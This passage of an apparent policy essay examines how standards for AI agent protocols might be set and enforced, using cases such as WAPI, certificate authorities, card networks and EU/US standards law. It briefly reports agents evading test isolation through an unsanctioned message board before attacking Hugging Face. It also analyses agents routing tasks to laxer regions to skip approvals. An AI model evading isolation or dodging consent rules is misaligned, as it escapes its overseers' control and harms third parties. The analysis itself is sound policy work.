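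If power determines the standards, the common protocol would likely suit American companies, which hold all eight platinum seats in the AAIF. The protocol's rules would likely shift if Chinese companies became more powerful.

If institutional fit decides who prevails, the result depends on the forum. The AAIF has no national delegations, so Europe's practice of agreeing on a position beforehand helps little there, and companies that employ a protocol's maintainers have the advantage. American companies should therefore want to keep the work in the AAIF, while European companies should prefer ISO. This argument applies the theory outside its original scope, because Büthe and Mattli developed it for fields with one undisputed standards body, which agent protocols do not yet have.

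Predictions based on market size are the most useful, because they distinguish interface rules from safety requirements. The United States and the EU agreed on the technical coordination of the internet and left much of it to private bodies, but each protected its own rules on privacy and speech. Governments will probably treat agent protocols the same way. Hardly any government cares whether a finished task is labelled "completed" or "done", but governments care a great deal about who may read an agent's log and whose approval counts.

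Harmonised safety requirements are also harder to achieve than they were in 2007. Drezner now counts China among the large markets whose governments must consent to any global rule. Going from two such markets to three raises the number of pairs of governments that have to agree from one to three.

### WAPI against Wi-Fi

China's attempt to impose its own security standard for wireless networks is a good test of all three theories because the dispute was about a protective feature.

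Wi-Fi's first security system, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), was weak. In November 2003, China's Ministry of Information Industry declared WEP inadequate and required wireless devices sold in China to use a Chinese standard, WAPI, by 1 June 2004. Updegrove (2004), in *Breaking Down Trade Barriers*, observes that China could instead have offered WAPI to everyone or joined the work on a replacement already under way at the IEEE, the engineers' association that writes the Wi-Fi standard.

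Foreign companies could get WAPI only through one of 24 Chinese companies, many of them potential competitors. The foreign companies feared they would have to hand over their chip designs in return. Cromer adds in *China's WAPI Policy* that it was unclear whether WAPI was more secure than Wi-Fi. China had a sound complaint about WEP, but its remedy looked designed to help Chinese companies.

Intel, Texas Instruments and Broadcom each said it would stop selling the affected products in China after 31 May. In March 2004 the US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative wrote to two Chinese vice premiers to protest. China gave way on 21 April. It suspended the mandate indefinitely, promised to revise WAPI in light of comments from Chinese and foreign companies, and agreed to take part in international work on wireless encryption, according to a summary by the US trade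 representative's office (USTR).

Updegrove suspects that the chip makers' threat mattered more than the letter. China imported 85% of the semiconductors it used in wireless devices and already had many computers that used Intel's Wi-Fi equipment. With the deadline six weeks away, China stood to lose the most from its own rule, at least in the short term.

China then submitted its draft, ISO/IEC's *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (2005), to ISO. Members voted on it in a fast-track ballot from 7 October 2005 to 7 March 2006, alongside 802.11i, the IEEE's replacement for WEP. The IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *Fast Track Executive Summary Letter* (2006) warned members that approving both would create a standard that contradicted itself.

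WAPI lost badly, though reports of its support differ. InformationWeek reported that 22% of members supported WAPI and 86% supported 802.11i, so some apparently voted for both. China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* puts WAPI's support at eight of 25 members, or 32%. Members objected that China had developed WAPI in relative secrecy, had not disclosed some of its security algorithms, and had made it incompatible with existing Wi-Fi. Some also complained of intense lobbying. InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat* reports that the Chinese group behind WAPI claimed to have 49 pieces of evidence that the IEEE had misled voters, and asked ISO to investigate. ISO/IEC (2006) published 802.11i as part of the international standard.

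WAPI survived in China. In the WTO's *Questions and Comments from the United States to China* (2009), American officials say that China at first approved no phones with Wi-Fi, so foreign makers had to disable the feature on phones sold there. In 2009 China began to approve phones with Wi-Fi, but only if they also supported WAPI. Chinese officials said no written rule required this.

### How the theories fare

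The contrast between 2004 and 2009 supports the theories based on power and market size. In 2004 China depended on imported chips, and it backed down. By 2009 the American officials were calling China the world's leading market for mobile phones, and it could make WAPI a condition of sale. But its market was not large enough to spread WAPI abroad. The same officials knew of no rival to Wi-Fi that was in use on a commercial scale anywhere.

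The ISO vote fits the emphasis on early involvement, because the IEEE had built 802.11i in an open process, while China brought ISO a largely finished text. China also lost despite having a single national position, so unity is evidently not enough. The letter from three US cabinet members fits less well with the claim that governments play little part in such disputes, though it concerned China's mandate and not the ISO vote.

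The objection to undisclosed algorithms is the part of the case most useful for agent protocols. If a government required proof of a traveller's approval in a format that only a few domestic companies could license, other countries would have good reason to suspect protectionism, even if the proof worked well. A published format that anyone may use would be much harder to attack. Japan gave other countries similar reason for suspicion in 1986, when a consumer-safety association adopted a standard that no foreign maker's skis met, supposedly because Japanese snow was different. Büthe and Mattli report that Japan withdrew the standard only when the season's sales were effectively over.

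Requiring phones to support WAPI also did not protect them on networks that used ordinary Wi-Fi. A requirement for safety extensions has the same limit, because a government can make every agent support an approval record without ensuring that any hotel asks for one.

### The American, Chinese and European positions

The United States supports standards written by industry. When NIST announced its agent initiative in February 2026, its stated aims included security, interoperability and "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". An executive order of January 2025 had already committed the government to sustaining American dominance in AI (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*). Leaving the writing to industry makes sense for the United States because American companies already control the leading protocols. But the stated aim of dominance gives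 other governments a reason to want their own standard, even where MCP would serve them well.

China is pursuing two routes to influence agent standards. Its institutes develop standards at home and through the ITU, whose members are governments, while Huawei and Ant Group have joined the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). The AAIF said in October 2026 that Ant would contribute its experience with communication between agents and with tasks that a user has authorised across several systems. But as gold members, both companies have little formal power in the foundation. They can influence MCP and A2A if the maintainers like their proposals. If not, they can turn to the standards work at home and in the ITU.

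Chinese researchers show little sign of wanting isolation, though separate Chinese protocols are possible. Du and colleagues, of Tsinghua University and Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing, criticise MCP for leaving security to outside systems and say it needs shared rules for audits. They also judge the Agent Network Protocol, A2A's direct rival, too immature in deployment. They want less duplication among protocols, which is not an argument for a separate Chinese one.

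Earlier Chinese standards also had mixed origins. *Standards of Power*, by Suttmeier, Yao and Tan, examined six prominent cases and found that the motives, the participants and the state's role varied. *Technology standards in China*, by Breznitz and Murphree, calls the country "far from a single-minded strategic actor". Ant may have joined the AAIF simply because membership helps it sell its services.

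The European Union develops standards through its recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Its AI Act already requires documentation and monitoring for high-risk systems, so the EU has more use for standards on records and human oversight than for a new message format. Büthe and Mattli argue in *The New Global Rulers* that timely information and a single voice give countries more influence over international standards. If they are right, Europe should do well when ISO takes up those subjects. The EU has much less influence over whether MCP's maintainers build support for such records into the protocol.

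These positions would allow a common message format with different safety rules in each region. They also make a sham standard on oversight fairly likely. All three governments could agree in writing that people should oversee agents, but disagree about whether the traveller, the hotel or a public authority should do it. A company could cite the agreement in its advertising without changing its software.

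### Whether strict regional rules would spread

A profile of MCP is a version of the protocol that makes some options compulsory. Suppose the EU adopted one that required signed proof of approval for every payment, while other regions left the proof optional. Exporters might then follow the European rule in other markets too. Drezner calls this a race to the top and expects it when the government of one dominant market wants high standards, but none of the three large markets is dominant.

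The cost of maintaining two versions also affects whether a company applies a strict standard everywhere. Suppose Europe requires an approval step, and a travel-software company would lose €200,000 a year in bookings by including it elsewhere. The company will use the strict version everywhere if a separate European version costs €300,000 a year to maintain, but it will switch the step off outside Europe if that costs only €20,000 a year.

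Most agent software is probably closer to the second case. Phone makers faced a similar choice in China before 2009, and they disabled Wi-Fi in phones sold there but not in those sold elsewhere. Carmakers run separate crash tests for the United States and Europe because regulators use different dummies. Neither example involves agents, but both show that companies will tolerate regional versions for a long time.

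The ability to comply with a standard may spread further than compliance itself. If hotels in Lisbon refuse bookings without the proof, the maker of an American travel program has to add code to send it. An American bank could then demand the same proof at little extra cost to the maker. This is a reason to expect some spread, though it has not yet been documented for any agent protocol.

### Whether agents would take the laxest path

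Regional differences could also weaken protection in the region with stricter rules. One reason Faveri and colleagues give for making countries' rules consistent is to avoid "regulatory venue shopping", in which international companies choose the most convenient rules. They raise this as a general concern about AI companies and don't document agents doing it.

In Cato Unbound, Drezner argues against an older version of this fear, the race to the bottom, in which companies move to wherever regulation is weakest and governments lower their standards to keep them. He says that rules on data privacy and genetically modified food still differ widely between countries despite globalisation, and that governments of large markets can still set terms for anyone who wants to sell there.

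That reply is convincing for factories but weaker for agents. A factory owner won't move abroad to save 50 cents on one order. But an agent that could save 50 cents by skipping an approval can send that one task, at almost no cost, to a server in a region that doesn't require it, then use a local server for the next. The strict region's companies don't have to leave, and its government may not notice the change.

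The closest evidence that agents will take such detours is the unsanctioned message board that OpenAI's agents used before they attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were evading isolation in a test, not a regional law, so the incident shows only that agents can find and share a route their operators did not intend. It does not show how often a commercial agent would choose a foreign server because its rules were weaker.

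Routing a task through a region with looser rules gains little if a company in the stricter region checks the last step, as the traveller's European bank can with a payment. There is no such check on a passport number. Once the hotel's agent has passed the number to a taxi agent in a region with no rule against sharing, it can be copied repeatedly there without any European company receiving it.

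## Private gatekeepers that make voluntary rules binding

A gatekeeper is a private party that can refuse access to those who break a rule. When a gatekeeper controls something everyone needs, the voluntary rules it enforces become commercially mandatory. For example, a card network can refuse a charge that lacks proof of the traveller's approval, even if no law requires the proof. If the hotel can't do without card payments, it has to supply the proof.

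There have to be few gatekeepers, or the hotel will move to one that asks for less. They also have to be able to tell who complies, and their threat to exclude has to be credible even though each exclusion costs them business. A gatekeeper also needs a reason to act, usually that it loses something itself when things go wrong.

Suppose a payment company earns €2,000 a month from a hotel chain whose agents charge cards without approval. If the resulting disputes cost the company €500 a month, it will keep the chain as a customer. If they cost €3,000, it will demand a change or drop the chain. The travellers' losses affect this decision only if the payment company bears some of them.

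### Browser makers and certificate issuers

Each browser or operating system has a list of certificate issuers it trusts. Certificates from an issuer that is not on the list are nearly worthless, because visitors to its customers' sites see a warning instead of the page. Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava (2024), in *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet*, put the combined share of Apple, Google and Microsoft at about 90% of browser use.

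Certificate issuers and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association founded in 2005. The rules had little force until July 2011, when an intruder broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar and forged certificates for major websites, including Google's. The big browser makers dropped DigiNotar within days of one another, and the Forum's first baseline requirements for website certificates took effect a year later.

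A ballot needs two-thirds of the certificate issuers' votes and a majority on the browser side to pass. Browser makers want certificates to expire quickly so that errors do not last, but issuers have customers who dislike renewing them.

| | September 2019 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed maximum life | 398 days, down from 825 | 47 days by March 2029, down from 398 |
| Issuers | 11 for, 20 against, 2 abstaining | 25 for, none against, 5 abstaining |
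| Browser side | 7 for, none against | 4 for, none against |
| Result | Failed | Passed |

After the first proposal failed, Apple imposed the 398-day limit itself, from September 2020. In a public discussion in March 2020, Wilson and Thayer (2020) described Apple's decision and asked whether Mozilla, which makes Firefox, should adopt the same limit. Mozilla and Google both adopted it. At least six issuers that had voted against the 2019 proposal, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, voted for the much stricter one in 2025. By then automatic renewal had made short certificate lifetimes easier to manage, but the issuers also knew that voting no might not stop the change.

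An expiry date is also very easy to enforce because every browser can read it. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) contrasts it with revocation, in which an issuer cancels a certificate early and browsers have to find out. Revocation often fails because several parties have to act. The five-minute permission token that replaced the stop command in the Lisbon booking has the same advantage over that command.

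Browser makers also made certificate issuers' conduct easier to check. In 2013, Google employees proposed public logs of certificates so that a website's owner could spot a forged one. Many issuers objected to the extra work, but by 2023 Google and Apple required certificates to be logged.

### Removing an issuer with 30% of the market

Symantec had issued more than 30% of the certificates that were valid in January 2015. In March 2017, Google announced that an inquiry into 127 faulty Symantec certificates had grown to cover at least 30,000, and proposed to phase out Chrome's trust in the company's certificates. Blocking all of Symantec's certificates at once would have cut Chrome's users off from many sites and taught people to ignore warnings. Google observed that when only one browser rejects an issuer, users often blame the browser.

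Under the final schedule in Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Chrome would reject older Symantec certificates from April 2018 and nearly all the rest from that October. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. Even the largest issuer could not hold out against Google, but Google needed well over a year to withdraw trust safely.

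The next large removal was less disruptive because Chrome rejected only certificates issued from 12 November 2024 and accepted older ones until they expired. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures at the issuer, Entrust. Wilkinson (2024), in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, admitted on Entrust's behalf that it had given customers extra time to replace faulty certificates, although the Forum's rules required revocation within five days. Entrust had put its paying customers' convenience ahead of a rule that protected other people. Entrust (2025) announced the sale of its certificate business to Sectigo in January 2025.

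Certificates improved over this period. Grindal and colleagues cite research that found errors in more than 12% of certificates issued in 2012 and breaches of any standard in only 0.02% of those issued in 2017. Pressure from browsers doesn't explain all of the improvement, because a few large issuers that almost never make mistakes had taken over most of the market.

### Card networks: an audit and a shift in losses

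The PCI Data Security Standard, which dates from 2004, tells businesses how to protect card numbers, for example by encrypting them and logging who accesses them. Five card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, founded the council that maintains it. The networks hold the banks that process card payments to the standard, and these banks hold shops to it by contract. A shop that breaks the standard can owe its bank fees and, in the worst case, lose the ability to take cards.

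Shops can comply on the day of the audit and fail later. The US retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and by the end of the year intruders had stolen about 40 million of its customers' card numbers. The standard still made basic precautions a normal part of taking cards, which no law had done for most shops. But rules requiring AI agents to keep an activity log or obey a stop command would depend on the same kind of occasional audit.

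The networks used a different method to spread chip cards in the United States. Chips are harder to copy than magnetic stripes because they produce a new code for each payment. From 1 October 2015, a shop without a chip terminal bore the loss if somebody paid there with a counterfeit copy of a chip card. Banks had usually borne that loss before. The networks did not exclude anyone, and shops could keep swiping cards if they accepted the risk.

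This rule needed hardly any policing. When a cardholder disputed a payment, the bank could check the payment record to see whether the terminal had read a chip, and so who had to pay. In the earlier formula, *p* × *L* > *c*, the chance *p* that a shop would pay for its choice was therefore close to 1 whenever a counterfeit turned up.

| | September 2015 | One year later | June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
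| US businesses or locations that accepted Visa chip cards | 392,000 | 1.46 million | 3.7 million |

The middle figure comes from Visa's *One Year Anniversary of U.S. Chip Card Launch Marks Significant Progress* (2016) and the others from a later update. Visa (2019) also reported that losses from counterfeit cards had fallen by 87% at shops that had upgraded and by 62% at all US shops. These are Visa's own figures, and they leave out online fraud, which a chip can't prevent because the thief only has to type in a card number. Agents make nearly all their payments online, so those payments would need a signed approval in place of the chip.

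### Why Do Not Track failed

Do Not Track was a signal that browsers could send with every request to ask websites not to track the user across the web. Researchers proposed it in 2009, and the main browsers had added it by 2012. A W3C working group spent years trying to agree on how websites should respond to it. In 2012 Microsoft announced that it would switch the signal on by default, and advertisers replied that the signal no longer expressed a user's choice. Yahoo stopped honouring it in 2014, and the W3C group closed in January 2019 without finishing a standard.

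The gatekeepers were the same few browser makers that had disciplined Symantec, so their number does not explain the failure. A browser could not see what a website did with its records after receiving the signal, and no browser maker was willing to block the sites that ignored it. Google, which makes the most popular browser, also earned most of its money from advertising.

Apple later pursued much the same aim with a method it could enforce alone, without any promises from websites. In March 2020 its Safari browser began blocking all third-party cookies, the small files that advertisers use to recognise a person across different sites.

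| Condition | Certificates | PCI standard | Chip cards | Do Not Track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few gatekeepers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checkable conformance | Mostly, from the certificates and public logs | Partly, by audit | Yes, from the payment record | No |
| Credible threat | Yes, in stages | Yes, though mostly charges | Yes, by moving losses | No |
| A loss the gatekeeper bears | Attacks on its own services and users | Fraud losses at its member banks | The same | Very little |

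A rule that an agent must ask the traveller before sharing a passport number looks a lot like Do Not Track, because the receiving company can ignore the rule in private and no gatekeeper loses much when it does. The payment card chip is a closer comparison for a rule that every charge must carry a signed approval.

### Candidates for agents

Several organisations could become gatekeepers for agents, though most of them lack at least one of the conditions.

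| Candidate | What it asks for | What it can withhold | Whom the rule mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP registry | Proof that a publisher controls the name it uses | A listing | Users and developers, against impostors |
| Model makers' tool directories | Review, a privacy policy and labels for risky tools | A place in ChatGPT or Claude | The user, and the model maker's reputation |
| Cloud platforms | No attacks or other abuse | Computing power | Third parties and the platform |
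| Payment schemes | Identified agents and proof of what the user authorised | Payment, or protection from losses | The cardholder, banks and merchants |
| Certification schemes | Tests and audits | A certificate | The business customer |
| Insurers | Controls that reduce claims | Cover, or a low premium | The insurer and its policyholder |

The registry is the weakest of these gatekeepers. Pouryousef and colleagues found many more MCP server addresses than the registry lists, so a server can evidently find users without being listed. A listing is also no guarantee of how a server behaves.

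Directories have more power because they put a tool in front of a model maker's whole customer base. By the end of 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic required developers to label tools that can change or delete data. These labels help the host decide when to ask the user for confirmation. They are optional in MCP, but the directories made them a condition of listing. Users could also connect a server by entering its address, so the condition did not cover every tool they used.

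Cloud platforms could quickly stop a misbehaving agent by suspending its owner's account. They have some reason to do so, because other networks may block a platform that sends out attacks. But they mostly see traffic and complaints, and a wrongful €320 charge looks like any other message from the hotel's server. Cloud platforms are therefore plausible enforcers of rules against break-ins, but poor enforcers of rules about consent.

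Payment schemes come closest to meeting all four conditions. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which supports purchases by agents in travel and retail, requires agents to register before they can pay. A Visa programme lets merchants recognise an approved agent by its signature. Google's AP2 records what the user authorised, and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent has a similar purpose.

In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, lists three requirements for such payments. The agent needs an identity that others can verify, the user has to set limits on what it may do, and every action must trace back to a person who can withdraw the agent's authority. These requirements would cover the spending limit and much of the approval step in the Lisbon booking. FIDO can write the format for them but can't refuse a payment,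 so the format will bind the hotel only if card networks or banks require it.

The networks could push businesses to adopt signed approvals without rejecting charges that lack them. As in 2015, they could make the hotel bear the loss on any disputed agent payment that arrived without a signed approval. A small hotel could wait a year before upgrading, at its own risk, and the businesses with the most disputes would probably upgrade first.

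One certification scheme for agents, AIUC-1, already exists, and it comes from a company that also arranges insurance for agents. According to PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing an industry body to test and audit AI more broadly, but developers disagree about who should evaluate models and how often. The body would also need a gatekeeper to make its tests binding, because a company that fails a voluntary test can otherwise carry on as before.

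### Licensed auditors and insurers

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a more ambitious version of private enforcement. They worry that many limited agents, trading and delegating through protocols such as MCP and A2A, could together acquire abilities that none has alone. They want such agents to operate inside controlled markets. An agent would need an identity tied to a legal owner to enter, and would have to deposit money before taking on high-stakes work. It would forfeit the deposit if it behaved maliciously or negligently.

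Licensed private auditors and insurers would help enforce the standards of these markets. Auditors would compete to certify that agents meet public safety goals, and insurers would charge more to cover riskier agents or refuse to cover them. Since hardly any hotel has the time and skill to check agents itself, auditors and insurers would do it instead.

The history of website certificates is a warning about competing auditors. Certificate issuers were also private companies that competed for fees from those they vouched for. By 2005, several large issuers believed that cheap certificates were driving standards down, and standards rose only after browser makers began to police the issuers. Auditors of agents would face the same temptation to please the companies that pay them. Whoever licenses these auditors would have to police them as browser makers policed Symantec, and be equally willing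 to end a large auditor's business.

Insurers have better incentives because they pay for their mistakes. But the approval step in the earlier example costs the hotel €12 a day, or €4,380 a year. If the step reduces expected claims by €3,000 a year, an insurer can take only about that much off the premium, so the hotel still saves money by skipping the step. Insurance makes the step compulsory only if the hotel must have cover and no insurer will sell it without the step. Insurers also pay only for harm that their policies cover, so harm to an outsider who can't make a claim against the hotel doesn't affect the premium.

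Tomašev and colleagues recognise a similar problem for the agents themselves. Safety checks add cost and delay, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. They propose making safety certificates valuable enough that certified agents can charge more, though they concede that it isn't always possible to estimate the risks of complex tasks in advance. They also warn that powerful interests, or the agents, could capture the central systems that enforce the rules.

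### Harm to outsiders

Website owners and web users have no vote in the CA/Browser Forum. Grindal and colleagues argue that browser makers represent users fairly well, because both want a web that people can trust. That argument is reasonable for forged certificates, which harm the browser's users directly. It is less convincing for Do Not Track, because users wanted privacy and the largest browser maker sold advertising.

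Symantec's failure also hurt the owners of sites that used its certificates. One participant in the discussion of Google's proposal complained that it would harm more than 30,000 "innocent bystanders". Others replied that the owners should blame Symantec. Both sides had a point, and Google's slow schedule was a sensible compromise.

With AI agents, the people most exposed to this problem have no contract with any gatekeeper. If the hotel's agent forwards a guest list to a taxi company, the payment network still earns its fee, the cloud platform sees ordinary traffic, and the model maker may never hear of it. Gatekeepers are likely to prohibit forwarding personal data only if they expect to pay for leaks or lose customers over them.

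### When a safety rule shuts out a rival

A gatekeeper that competes with the companies it oversees can use a safety rule against them. In a statement reproduced by CircleID (2017), Symantec complained that Google had singled it out although several certificate issuers had been involved. Grindal and colleagues argue that browser makers do not take part in the certificate market and gain nothing from arbitrary exclusions. This defence is too strong because Google runs its own issuer, Google Trust Services, as they mention.

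The outcomes are more reassuring. Symantec's and Entrust's certificate businesses went to DigiCert and Sectigo, not to Google. According to DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust, Apple and Mozilla stopped trusting new Entrust certificates in the same month as Chrome. Mozilla had no certificates to sell, and a plot by one gatekeeper is unlikely to explain a decision that others with different interests also reached.

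The chip-card rule led to a longer dispute. In March 2016 a Florida supermarket and a liquor store sued the card networks, alleging that they broke antitrust law by jointly shifting fraud losses to merchants. Digital Transactions reported that the defendants included EMVCo, the body through which the networks wrote the chip standard. Some merchants had bought new terminals to avoid these losses but still bore them while waiting for the certification that banks required.

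By October 2025, settlements with four networks came to $231.7 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Visa, Mastercard Ink $200 Million Deal in Charge-Liability Suit* (2025). Nilson Report's *Merchants Settle with Visa and Mastercard* reports that Visa and Mastercard admitted no wrongdoing and that the court had found no direct evidence of collusion. The rule very probably reduced fraud, but it also moved losses from banks to shops that had no say in it. A similar rule for agents would be fairer if the networks waited to start it until every hotel could get the necessary software approved.

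Model makers that run tool directories have a sharper conflict of interest, since they often sell tools that compete with the ones they list. They can easily defend requiring labels on tools that delete data if their own tools carry the same labels. Requiring tools to take payments only through the model maker's own service would be much harder to justify as a safety measure, because a competing service could carry the same signed approval.

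## How law turns a voluntary standard into a duty

Private gatekeepers mostly protect people whose losses cost the gatekeepers money. A legislature can also protect outsiders, such as a hotel guest whose passport number an agent passed to a company the guest never dealt with. But few legislators know how an access token works, so they often set a general duty and let a published standard supply the technical detail. American and European law differ on whose standards can supply it.

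### Whose standards count in the United States

The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires US federal agencies to use technical standards developed or adopted by "voluntary consensus standards bodies". An agency may use other standards if a consensus standard would conflict with the law or be impractical, but the agency's head must then explain the choice to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president.

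The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) gives five tests for a consensus body. None of them asks whether a government has recognised it. Applied to MCP's governance, they come out roughly like this:

| Test | What it requires | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties can take part meaningfully, without discrimination | Partly, since outsiders can write proposals but not adopt them |
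| Balance | No single interest dominates decisions | Doubtful, since all its leaders work for eight companies |
| Due process | Published procedures, notice, time to review drafts, fair handling of conflicts | Partly |
| Appeals | Somebody impartial hears procedural appeals | Doubtful, since nobody stands above the lead maintainers |
| Consensus | General agreement, after fair consideration of objections | No, since two people have the final say |

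The IETF would probably pass all five. American law is therefore open to consortia, but more open to some than to others.

Agencies could come to use MCP in two other ways. A consensus body could adopt its text, because the Act covers standards that such a body has "developed or adopted". Under the circular, agencies may also use other suitable standards where no consensus standard exists. Where one exists but would be impractical, they should consider alternatives that are "widely utilized in the marketplace". Wide use can therefore partly make up for a closed process.

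All of this binds agencies, not hotels. An agency can impose a standard on a hotel only if another statute lets it regulate what the hotel does. It then usually incorporates the standard by reference, which means its regulation cites the text and makes it part of the rule. The agency has to explain what the standard contains and how affected companies can get a copy. Getting a copy is a real problem when a standards body charges a high price, but anyone can read MCP and A2A for free.

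The citation covers only the edition the agency names. If a regulator had cited the November 2025 version of MCP, that version would have remained the law until the regulator finished a new rulemaking, even after the July 2026 revision. The circular tells agencies to update such references promptly, but a federal rule with a public comment period can easily take longer to change than MCP does.

Procurement avoids some of these problems. An agency that buys travel services can require signed approval records in its contract without any power to regulate hotels, and can change the requirement in the next contract. The requirement's reach depends on how much the agency buys. In the earlier example, a company adopted the safeguard once partners accounting for more than 20% of its business insisted on it. Federal bookings might exceed that share at a hotel beside a large federal office, but they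 won't at a hotel in Lisbon. The federal HTTPS mandate had the same narrow reach.

### Whose standards count in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a specification with which compliance "is not compulsory". A harmonised standard is a European standard that supports EU legislation and that a recognised organisation adopted at the European Commission's request. Only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can adopt European standards. The procedure has four steps:

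1. The Commission requests a standard and sets its required content and a deadline.
2. The organisation has one month to accept or refuse.
3. It drafts and adopts the text by consensus. Since an amendment in 2022, only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide whether to accept the request and adopt the result.
4. The Commission checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

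A company such as Anthropic could send experts to the drafting meetings through a national body, but it would have no final vote of its own. Anthropic does have a seat on the AAIF's governing board.

Publication gives the standard its legal effect. Under Article 40 of the AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*), a high-risk system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities must then disprove conformity.

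A provider can still ignore the standard and prove its compliance another way. Suppose following the standard costs €50,000, while designing another method and documenting that it meets the Act costs €120,000. Most providers will follow the standard, so the presumption makes it close to mandatory commercially even though it remains legally optional.

Under *Article 41* of the AI Act, the European Commission can also write the rules itself, as "common specifications", if two conditions are met. First, the standards organisations must have refused its request for a standard, missed the deadline, dealt inadequately with fundamental rights or delivered something that doesn't match the request. Second, there must be no suitable standard listed in the Official Journal or likely to appear there within a reasonable period.

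Common specifications carry the same presumption, but a provider that departs from them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If a harmonised standard later covers the same ground, the Commission repeals the overlapping part.

A formal body must adopt an AAIF specification before European law can give it weight as a harmonised standard. These texts mostly support the common view that it has no legal weight otherwise, but Article 41 does not specify where the Commission must get the text of a common specification. The Commission could in principle take a signed approval format from a consortium. It would have to consult an advisory forum, go through a committee of member states and get permission to use the text. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, describes the copyright question as unresolved.

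Public procurement offers a second route. The European Commission's *Identification of ICT specifications* explains that the Commission can approve specifications from outside the formal standards bodies for public buyers to cite. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012*, such a specification needs market acceptance, which working implementations from different vendors can demonstrate. MCP would easily meet that requirement. The developer must also be a non-profit, as the Linux Foundation is, and use a consensus process that favours no particular stakeholder. MCP fits this last requirement poorly because its lead maintainers have the final say, which could count against it with public buyers in both Europe and the United States. Changing that arrangement might do more for MCP's legal standing than submitting it to ISO.

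The Commission proposed a new regulation in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. They would also allow wider use of outside specifications and let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), Adach, writing for OpenForum Europe, which campaigns for open technology, expects open-source communities to benefit significantly.

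The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree, so for now the formal bodies keep their privileged position. Even the faster timetable is slow for agents. A four-year project starting in January 2027 would finish in January 2031, more than three years after the first postponed AI Act duties begin.

### How trade law favours international standards

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits how governments write such rules. As the Office of Management and Budget summarises it, a government that needs a technical regulation must base it on the relevant international standard, if one exists or will soon be completed, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's purpose. The agreement does not require governments to regulate.

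The agreement doesn't list which bodies write international standards. In 2000 a WTO committee set out principles for international standards, including openness and consensus. American agencies judge each standard by these principles, so an IETF standard can count as international. The European Union instead names ISO, the IEC and the ITU as the international bodies. If the EU required its own format for approval records after the IETF had published one, American officials could complain that the EU had ignored an international standard, and European officials could reply that the IETF's format wasn't an international standard.

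This gives a protocol's developers some reason to seek ISO's approval, since both sides would accept the result as international. That reason is weaker for agents because the agreement covers only goods. It would cover a phone or a household robot, but an agent that books rooms over the internet is probably a service, so the rule might not apply to it. Under a separate agreement on government procurement, public buyers are expected to describe the performance they want and, where appropriate, to use international standards.

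### Standards as evidence in court

A court can give legal weight to a standard even if no legislature planned it. In American negligence cases, courts consider published standards and common practice when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. Standards written by consortia can also serve as evidence, so the courts are the easiest way for an AAIF specification to gain legal weight, but also the least predictable.

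Following the industry's practice isn't a complete defence. In 1928, two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. The crews would have heard the weather warnings if they had had working radio receivers, but few tugs carried them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. A hotel that skipped the approval step could therefore lose in court even if most hotels skipped it and MCP only recommended it.

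Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that opinion, later expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of that harm. The condition for compliance given earlier, *p* × *L* > *c*, looks much the same, but its *L* was the company's own penalty. Hand's *L* is the victim's loss. Suppose skipping the approval saves the hotel 50 cents per booking, and one booking in 500 then ends in a wrongful charge of €320. The expected harm is 64 cents, so the hotel should have asked. In practice hardly any traveller will sue over €320, and the hotel knows this.

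Legislators can make the outcome more predictable by naming the standards that count. Faveri and colleagues describe Colorado's 2024 AI law as the first comprehensive state law of its kind for private companies. The law required reasonable care to avoid discrimination. As first passed, it offered a defence to companies that corrected a violation and followed NIST's AI risk framework or ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. By late 2025, a task force was working on changes to the law.

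California's suit against OpenAI will test liability for agents more directly. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that the state considers the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable and blames it on inadequate safeguards. If the case reaches judgment, the court may have to decide how a careful developer would have contained its agents. A published standard on isolating agents during tests would be useful evidence for whichever side it supported. Since January 2026, California law has also barred companies from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously.

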